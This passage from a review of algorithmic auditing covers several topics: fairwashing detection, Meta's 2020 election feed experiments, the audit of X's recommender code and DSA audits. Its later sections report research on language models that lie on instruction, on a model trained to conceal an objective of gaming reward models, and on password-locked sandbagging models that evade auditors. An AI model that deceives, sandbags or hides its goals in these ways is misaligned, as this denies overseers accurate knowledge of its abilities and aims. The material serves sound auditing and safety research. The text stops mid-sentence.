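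The researchers acknowledge that the tolerance was too small for the theorem in some settings, but by their own formula it was too small in all seven. They therefore assumed that the provider would erase its whole gap under the new protocol, whereas in the ordinary audit it erased only half. That assumption alone doubles the share of answers that the provider changes, and this doubling accounts for nearly all of the reported improvement.

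If regulators could search the Ad Library in this way, Meta would not see their keywords. Meta could still clean up the results for every search on the agreed list, but if the list were long enough, it would have to remove many more scams to do so. The regulators would still learn little about scams that could not be found with any of the keywords.

### Checking the answers against other evidence

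An auditor can also look for false answers using information the provider does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that the auditor collect examples with known correct answers and flag any provider that gets too many of them wrong. The idea is that changing answers to look fair tends to make them less accurate.

This only requires the provider to answer queries, but the auditor must keep its examples secret. A provider that knows both the examples and the permitted error can choose answers that are fair enough and accurate enough to pass. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have declared the provider unfair before asking anything. Public benchmark datasets are therefore a poor basis for this kind of audit.

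How well the method works depends on the examples. In the paper's main theorem, the chance of detection is zero if the correct answers already satisfy the fairness test, because the auditor should then expect fair-looking answers. The chance approaches 1 as the amount of change needed to make the correct answers fair approaches the permitted error. The theorem assumes that an honest provider stays within that error, but an auditor who set the limit too low would accuse honest companies with mediocre models.

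In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) compare the provider's answers with a second source, data collected from what ordinary users see. Platforms build special interfaces for auditors under European law, and a platform could run one model behind that interface and another for its users. They prove that an auditor who sees only the special interface cannot detect false answers that satisfy the fairness test, however many queries it sends. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for data access and its public one.

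Some mismatches between two sources are innocent. For example, a public page may not state a person's gender, so the auditor has to guess it from the name. If the guess is right 94.2% of the time, an honest provider will produce a mismatch in 5.8% of checks. If the provider has altered 10% of the answers, the rate rises to

$$0.1 \times 0.942 + 0.9 \times 0.058 \approx 0.146$$

In 127 checks, the auditor would then expect about 19 mismatches instead of 7. In an experiment on US census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time using 127 such checks out of 750 queries. The auditor has to measure the accuracy of its guesses independently, because a provider that supplies the figure can understate it and pass off false answers as guessing errors.

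This comparison doesn't require the provider's help, but the provider must not be able to tell the auditor apart from ordinary users. The method would not have worked against Meta's clean-up in Japan, because Meta deleted the scams from both the library and the platform, so the two sources would have matched for each advertisement. Regulators would instead have needed to estimate how common scams were in people's feeds, perhaps with volunteers' browser extensions like those in the Facebook panel study.

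Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise by sharing the work. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that organisations such as hospitals and employers each query a model with their own private records and exchange only the totals. They assume that the provider cannot distinguish these queries from normal traffic. They worry more about participants who secretly work for the provider. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 0.23 look acceptable. Their defence gives less weight to auditors whose new reports do not fit their earlier ones. In the simulations, it stopped very and moderately unfair models from passing even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, but models close to the limit were harder to judge.

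Cryptographic proofs require much more from the provider. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a statement about its model is true, for instance that its decisions meet a fairness rule, without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues note that the company has to take an active part and may need a lot of computing power. Auditors can also use secure hardware to protect the integrity of a test, but they then have to trust the manufacturer. With white-box access, they could also look for signs of altered answers inside the model.

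### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every query truthfully and then switch to a model that gives the same answers to those queries but behaves differently on others. The old answers have to stay the same because the auditor could repeat the queries. Le Merrer and Tredan also point out this risk, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies it.

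The auditor's protection then depends on how much one answer restricts the others. A lender that approves everyone above an income line cannot approve one applicant and refuse a richer one, so a few well-chosen queries near the line reveal almost the whole rule. With a very flexible model, the auditor cannot infer the decision about one applicant from the decision about another. Godinot and colleagues prove that, for such models, no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling.

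The guarantee from random sampling is also very weak. A parity gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. If the auditor checks a share $s_1$ of one group and $s_0$ of the other, the range of gaps that a replacement model could have is still

$$2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

An auditor who has checked 10% of each group has therefore narrowed the range only from 2 to 1.8.

Less flexible models should be easier to audit, and the experiments mostly support this. Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of four common types of model on data about student grades, reoffending and income. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were easy to audit. But a provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose a hard-to-audit configuration and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This makes the result more worrying for audits of companies with a reason to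 cheat than for audits in general.

Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could add after passing an audit. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves half of each, so there is no gap in approval rates. The lender could raise the gap to 1 by approving the other 500 applicants in one group and refusing the 500 it had approved in the other. If the auditor has checked 400 of the 1,000 decisions this would change, the lender can still change the other 600 and create a gap of 0.6. This assumes that the auditor chose the 400 most useful cases and that the lender's model can fit any answers. The logistic regression models and neural networks in their experiments allowed less manipulation than this, but larger audits did not eliminate it.

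Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than query access. That seems right, but seeing the model's weights on the day of the audit would not prevent the provider from replacing the model the following week. The auditor would also need to return unannounced with new queries, or have the provider commit to a particular model and prove that later answers come from that model.

### When the auditor tests the wrong population

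Even an honest provider's answers can mislead an auditor who does not know the deployment population, as in the earlier example of the lender whose two applicant groups had different incomes. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its demographic parity gap between men and women in California was 0.01. They then measured the gap as an auditor without the Californian data might, using the population of another US state. The estimates were wrong by about 0.13 on average. Under a limit of 0.2, an auditor using data from Nebraska, Utah or any of four other states would have reached the wrong verdict.

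Hiding the audit set would not correct this error if the candidate set came from the wrong population. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the error can be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations. If that distance is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fair model can appear to have a gap of 0.2.

The proposed remedy is for the provider to run the model on its own records and give the auditor a disguised version of the results. The provider can randomly alter some entries, and the auditor then corrects for the known rate of alteration. Or it can generate artificial records that preserve the relationships between group, outcome and decision. Both methods satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the released data can depend on any one person. In the experiments, this approach gave much more accurate estimates than querying the model with randomly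 generated profiles.

The main results, however, use a weak privacy setting. Differential privacy protects people better when a number called the privacy budget is smaller. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set it to 10, so adding or removing one person's record could make a given result up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. They cite typical values of 0.01 to about 1.1, though Apple has reported using 4 and 8. With smaller budgets, the fairness estimates became less accurate.

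The remedy also depends on an honest provider. A lender that wanted to look fair could change the recorded decisions before disguising the records, and the auditor would have nothing to check them against. To detect this, a regulator would need the legal power to inspect a sample of the original records and compare the decisions with those that applicants received.

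## Meta's 2020 election study and X's published code: cooperation on the platform's terms

A cooperating provider can let researchers change its live system for real users, which no outside tester can do. Meta did this around the 2020 US presidential election, when it let academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that decides what its users see. Both companies gave outsiders far more than answers to queries, but each decided what to leave out.

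### The feed experiments of 2020

Facebook and Instagram normally rank posts with an algorithm. Critics who blamed this ranking for political polarisation often proposed going back to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested the idea in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), as part of a project that paired Meta's researchers with 17 outside academics.

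*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Meta recruited American adults in August 2020 by placing survey invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants agreed to share records of their activity on the platform, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group got the chronological feed while a control group kept the algorithmic one. For a companion experiment on reshared posts, Facebook advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and only 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers therefore weighted their results by characteristics such as predicted ideology and number of friends, to make the sample more representative.

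People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the control group, and their exposure to uncivil content was lower by almost half. But after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes a companion experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

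### Sixty-three emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 election. These "break glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They changed the control group's algorithmic feed, so the election study had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was modifying during the experiment.

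Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a different Meta dataset, which records views of widely shared links. They covered more than a thousand news sources over about a year. Between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower than at other times. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the two-thirds increase described above. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

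They gave several reasons for caution. The two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. One uses ratings of news outlets, while the other counts every post by users with two or more reports against them. The periods overlap only partly. A surge in false claims after the election may also have hidden some of the effect, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than the 24% measured.

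The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes began and ended. A leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the US Capitol describes 12 of them. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, summarises it in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 60% rating lost 60% of its distribution. Meta withdrew this measure in early December, after withdrawing another on November 30 that demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. The control group's algorithm therefore changed again before the experiment ended, and the period Bagchi and colleagues examined includes weeks when some of the measures were off.

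Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with whatever algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Their reply is a fair defence of the measurement, but the warning did not tell readers that the ranking system had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, by critics of the project, says that none of its original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

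Meta told the editor of *Science*, Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could adjust its algorithm to look better in a study, but they do not accuse Meta of doing so. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the measures in October 2020, and the election is enough to explain them. In Japan, by contrast, Meta's staff cleaned up the searches they expected regulators to run.

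### How much a changed baseline matters

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the 40.9% figure. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is indexed to 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic share by 24% for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have produced a share of 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. If they had applied only from November 3, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it would have produced about 68. The ordinary algorithm's share would then be 22% to 32% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 40.9% lower.

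On the same assumptions, the emergency changes would have needed to cut the untrustworthy share by about 73% during those 51 days to account for the whole gap. The ordinary algorithm therefore probably did show people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, though by a smaller margin than the paper reported. The calculation treats the two definitions of "untrustworthy" as equivalent and assumes the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. Comparing the two randomised groups separately before and after November 3 would give a better answer.

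The result on attitudes is harder to correct. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm polarises people more than the emergency version did, the experiment would not have detected the difference. Some evidence suggests that this did not matter much. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, which reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes. A 24% reduction seems unlikely to have had a larger effect. But Meta's emergency measures also demoted hate speech and incitement, which the 70% experiment did not target.

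Even with a stable algorithm, the experiment could not have shown what would happen if Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed. Like the browser-extension experiments, it left out any effect of ranking on what people choose to post, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes. Users with chronological feeds still see posts that other people wrote to suit the algorithm.

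### "Independence by permission"

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe its work. He spent more than 500 hours on meetings and interviews. In an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he called the studies trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future collaborations.

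Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from the company and had the final say over methods and interpretation. Meta kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not work with the data on their own computers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could test removing the algorithm or having it show less of certain content, but Meta did not let them invent new kinds of intervention, such as a new feature to reduce polarisation.

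Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project was using. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

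The emergency changes may have gone unexamined for a similar reason. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the project's researchers had not discussed them much. Meta could therefore be right that it was forthcoming, and the academics may never have worked out what the changes meant for their control group.

Experiments of this kind generally require a platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). The paper comes from CSMaP, the New York University centre that the project's co-leader Joshua Tucker helps to direct. Researchers can use browser extensions without a platform's permission, but only on computers.

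### X publishes its code

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk said anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A major update in September 2025 added Grok, X's own language model, to the systems that label, filter and rank posts.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the 2025 version. Audits of source code are rare. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one, and it did not concern a recommender system. X's release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end, so they worked backwards from what users see:

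1. They used X's public statements to list the components that the company described as live or new.
2. They started from the code that assembles the "For You" timeline and followed it to each of those components.
3. They set aside any code that the current timeline never calls.
4. They traced each signal that a component uses back to its source, until the source turned up in the release or the trail left it.
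5. They graded how much of each component an outsider can inspect, and recorded a "dead end" wherever running code depends on something X has not published.

An outsider can completely reconstruct the components in the first grade. In the second, the logic is visible but the settings are hidden. In the third, only the call to an outside service is visible. Components in the last grade appear only as a name.

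The third step, checking whether the code still ran, prevented serious mistakes. X had left old code in the release that refers to 36 parameters X no longer defines, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check, Bekavac and Mayer would have counted these parameters as withheld settings and might have criticised X for something it had stopped doing.

### Thirteen dead ends

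For each user, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model called Navi predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each one. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of engagement type *k* and $w_k$ is the weight that X gives to that type, a reply from someone the user does not follow gets the score

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times 0.75 \times \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

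One factor of 0.75 applies because the user doesn't follow the author, and the other because the post is a reply. Both are default values that X can override. The published default for every weight is zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real weights elsewhere.

The missing weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.101 and B scores 0.030, before other factors. An X document from 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, which changes the scores to 0.127 for A and 0.290 for B. An auditor who has the formula but not the weights cannot tell whether X favours posts that attract likes or replies.

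| What X withholds | Number of dead ends | What outsiders cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| The Navi model and an alternative called Phoenix; the services behind scores for shared interests; the data and settings behind users' reputation scores | 4 | How X scores a post |
| Grok's model and prompts; the definitions of its labels; its topic codes | 3 | Why Grok labels a post as spam or low quality |
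| The table of "evergreen" posts; the index of evergreen videos; the source of three kinds of verification badge; the product behind the video carousel | 4 | Who selects content for extra distribution, and how |
| The real values of 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok, Phoenix and other features | 2 | Which kinds of engagement X rewards, and which components run at all |

### What the code could settle

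The release was most useful for studying mechanisms that X had written explicitly in the code. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers no longer run in the 2025 version. But subscriber status is still an input to Navi, and without the model nobody outside X can tell whether it raises or lowers a post's score, or by how much.

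Grok can also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, model input or ranking factor in the release that uses it. They did find code, off by default, that can record how many posts of each leaning a user has been shown. It is not known whether X has switched it on, or whether its advertising or other unpublished systems use the counts. A tester with fake accounts would probably not have discovered the label.

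All of these findings describe the published code, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the same code on its servers. In 2023, Musk said X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it because they had already started their audit and X's documentation still pointed to the older repository. Their audit is therefore better evidence about how X built its recommender in 2025 than about what users see now.

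An auditor who had Grok's weights and prompts would also need the labels that X has stored. X generates each label only once, and a language model may label the same post differently on a second run, so the auditor could not be sure of reproducing the label X used.

### Requests and fines under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, puts its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Under Article 40, researchers can request non-public data to study these risks once a national regulator has vetted them. Such a request can cover a whole platform, unlike those of Uber's drivers, who had the right to obtain only records about themselves.

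Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, who wrote *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), took part in consultations on how this would work. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal, disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest, and explain how they will handle the data. In late 2025, Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in February 2026 and predicted the process would be slow. Many researchers also need data to win grants, but need grants to pay for a long application.

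Some platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would prefer researchers to submit hypotheses for the platforms to test. Pierri and colleagues call this "independence by permission", but it would give researchers even less control than the academics had in Meta's 2020 study, where they at least chose the methods and checked the code. Other platforms hinted at possible legal action against researchers.

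Researchers also have to ask for data without knowing what a platform holds. An incomplete release like X's can help, because each gap in the code identifies something to request. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking for Navi's scores on matched posts with a paid badge switched on and off, to find out whether the badge increases a post's reach. Article 40 does not mention source code, but they see nothing in it that rules out access to code.

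X had published code, but in December 2025 the Commission still fined it €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. X had given researchers inadequate access to data, its public repository of advertisements fell short of the rules, and its blue checkmark misleadingly suggested that X had verified users who had only paid for a subscription. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts. The Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok's use in the EU.

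A fine is a reasonable response when a platform refuses a request, because both sides know what it withheld. Partial disclosure is harder to address because someone has to work out what is missing, as Bekavac and Mayer did, before a regulator can demand it. A system that changes during a study can mislead researchers even if they receive everything they asked for. Guess and colleagues had their data, and more of it would have revealed the problem only if it included the dates on which Meta changed the feed.

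### Yearly audits by professional firms

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year. These auditors can interview staff and inspect internal documents and code samples. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed an assurance standard derived from financial auditing, where a control that works when tested will usually keep working.

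Methods varied even within one audit firm, EY. Platforms that offer a choice of recommender settings must let users change them easily. For YouTube, EY says it compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. In its nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the settings were available and easy to reach, which could be true even if they had no effect.

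The DSA also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Meta, EY took this standard to refer to the age users had stated. Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, which protects a 13-year-old who gives her real age but not one who registers as 19. For YouTube, EY said it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but the public report gives neither a method nor an accuracy figure.

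A third rule forbids targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. KPMG checked that TikTok blocks advertisements with prohibited keywords. This check would not detect an advertiser who used people's behaviour to target the same groups, or a delivery system that steered advertisements to groups the advertiser had not chosen, as Facebook's did with job advertisements.

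Solarova and colleagues argue that auditors reached negative conclusions when they admitted the limits of their evidence and positive ones when they made unsupported claims. If so, auditors have a reason to look less closely. But the evidence for this pattern comes almost entirely from audits of TikTok, where KPMG withheld one of its missing conclusions because of an open Commission investigation. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

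They recommend that auditors also test with simulated users, for instance by comparing the advertisements shown to accounts created for adults and minors. Such tests would have caught a setting that did nothing, and auditors would rely less on the platform's own account of itself. The tests would also bring back the usual weaknesses of an input-output audit, since a platform may recognise the accounts and simulated teenagers may not behave like real ones. The accounting firms may be slow to adopt these methods. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors would standardise the work in ways that left little room for ideas from research.

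KPMG ran into the same difficulty as the 2020 election study. It could not determine whether TikTok's recommender settings had worked throughout the review period, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to the system. Simulated users would not have provided that evidence, since nobody can test last year's algorithm. The auditor needed a dated record of every significant change, made at the time. Meta produced such a record for its emergency measures when the January 6 committee asked, although the full list has never become public.

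## Experiments that vary how much an auditor can see

Companies seldom let outsiders repeat the same audit with more access, so auditors rarely learn what they missed. Researchers can repeat an audit in the laboratory, using models they have trained or downloaded. They know each model's faults in advance and can control how much of the model an auditor sees.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho systematically varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing capacity. Companies and auditors argue less about the last two than about access. If more queries can make up for less access, an auditor who can't get more access can ask for more queries instead.

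In each experiment, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. Goyal and colleagues trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the audited model's output. The next level adds the numbers behind the output, such as a confidence score. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. "Data" means the number of queries, and "compute" means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. The scores are minimums, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

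### Estimating a fairness gap

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier takes five inputs, including membership in one of two groups, and answers yes or no. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of demographic parity gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers, then had it estimate the gaps of others from 4 to 100 queries each.

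Data and compute mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The small effect of access makes sense, because the gap depends only on the outputs. If an auditor simply counts approvals, splits *n* queries evenly between the groups, and finds approval rates near one half, the standard error of the estimated gap is

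$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2} + \frac{0.25}{n/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.1 with 100 queries, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 2,500 queries. An auditor that also sees the hidden layers for the same 100 applicants does not learn much about the applicants it has not tested.

The evidence that compute matters is less convincing. Subtracting one approval rate from another takes almost no computing power, but the probe had to learn to do it from a long list of numbers. With 100 queries, the list in the main experiment had 5,450 entries, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide. Part of the benefit of a larger probe therefore comes from how the researchers built the probes.

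The auditor's queries in the experiment also came from the same distribution that Goyal and colleagues used to calculate the true gap, so the results do not show what happens when the two distributions differ. According to Biswas and colleagues, pooling queries can reduce that problem because several auditors together cover more of the population than any one could alone.

Auditors can also learn more from each query by choosing it well. In *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains two models to imitate the system. Both must roughly reproduce the answers collected so far, but one has the largest fairness gap consistent with those answers and the other has the smallest. The auditor then queries the system with the texts on which the two models disagree most, and stops when the two models' gaps are close.

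The researchers tried this on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They measured the difference between groups in how well the detector ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. Getting the average error below 0.02 took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. That last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652. They also audited GPT-4.1-mini on identifying people's professions from short biographies, where the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. They had not planted any bias in that model, so the fivefold reduction is probably a better guide to real audits than the 41-fold reduction for the detector.

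Hartmann and colleagues in effect use more compute to make fewer queries. Their method still needs a large pool of texts with known correct answers and group labels, and it assumes that the provider answers honestly and does not switch to another model afterwards.

### Spotting an altered answer

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if a lender's model would refuse an applicant, the developer could find a similar applicant whom the model approves with about the same confidence, and report that response instead. Goyal and colleagues built this task from another 1,500 small classifiers. The probe received one query and one response at a time, and classified whether the response was the model's own response to that query.

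They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no output, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute the probe had. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the model's confidence score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. The average at full access was only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which hardly beat guessing at any level of access. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

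An auditor cannot tell from a bare "yes" which applicant it belongs to without another source for the true answer, such as the canaries or public comparison queries discussed in connection with Meta's advertisement library. The probe had no such source, so its score of 0.50 does not mean that auditors can never catch false answers from outputs alone.

The benefit of deeper access also depends on how the developer cheats. In this experiment, the developer hands over the hidden layers for the wrong applicant, and the probe can detect that they do not fit the query. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers is harder than flipping one answer. But a developer could run a second, fairer model on the right applicant, and its hidden layers would fit the query. A careless developer is much easier to catch. When the researchers dropped the requirement to match the model's confidence, the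 confidence score alone allowed near-perfect detection.

### Detecting lies by language models

The lie-detection task used four openly available language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and an instruction hidden from the probe tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, Llama called Bishkek "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine".

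| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words in the reply | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

*AUROC averaged over the four language models, using the largest probe.*

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Deeper layers and more compute added little. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well.

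The models behind these averages differed widely. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, which beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, the same two conditions scored 0.88 and 0.98. More transcripts could therefore replace access to hidden layers for Mistral but not for Qwen, and an auditor negotiating with a company would not know in advance which case applied. This complicates proposals to set standard tiers of access for every model.

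The scores without access to hidden layers are also lower than a real auditor could achieve. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply and had no general knowledge, whereas a real auditor could look up that Bishkek is a city, not a dish. Nearly every lie in this task is a wrong answer to a factual question, so an auditor could catch most of them by checking the facts. Hidden layers should be more useful when a model lies about something nobody else can check, such as what it knows.

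Goyal and colleagues tested some lies of this kind. They applied the probes, without retraining, to models that denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, gave such a user a wrong multiple-choice answer, or described their character as the opposite of what they normally claimed. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

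More access sometimes made the results worse. On the multiple-choice lies, the score for Llama fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On average, more training transcripts also slightly lowered the scores of probes that could see hidden layers. The likely reason is that these probes had learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, rather than a lie itself. But when Qwen denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87.

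### Searching for an unknown fault

Auditors can use a probe to look only for faults they have already defined. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the software that rates a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams found the objective. One successful approach used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

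This result is weak evidence for deeper access, although people often cite it. Only one team had to rely on the API, and a different team might have succeeded. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Training data may have been unusually revealing here, because this kind of planted fault can come from training on documents that describe it. The game included no models without a planted fault, so it could not measure false alarms.

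A later game did include innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were hiding their abilities.

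In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could query the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three benign models, which the other team had given distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. Activation probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

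The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so the auditors could not always tell a hidden ability from a newly learned one. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

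Being allowed to train the models therefore helped more with removing the deception than with detecting it. This may be enough for an auditor who needs to know what a model can do but not whether it was hiding that ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to. They could not estimate how often their methods would work because the study had only one team and ten models, including five from a trial game.

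Human teams cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods to plant 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was inventing citations. The agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

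With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools did not use the model's internals:

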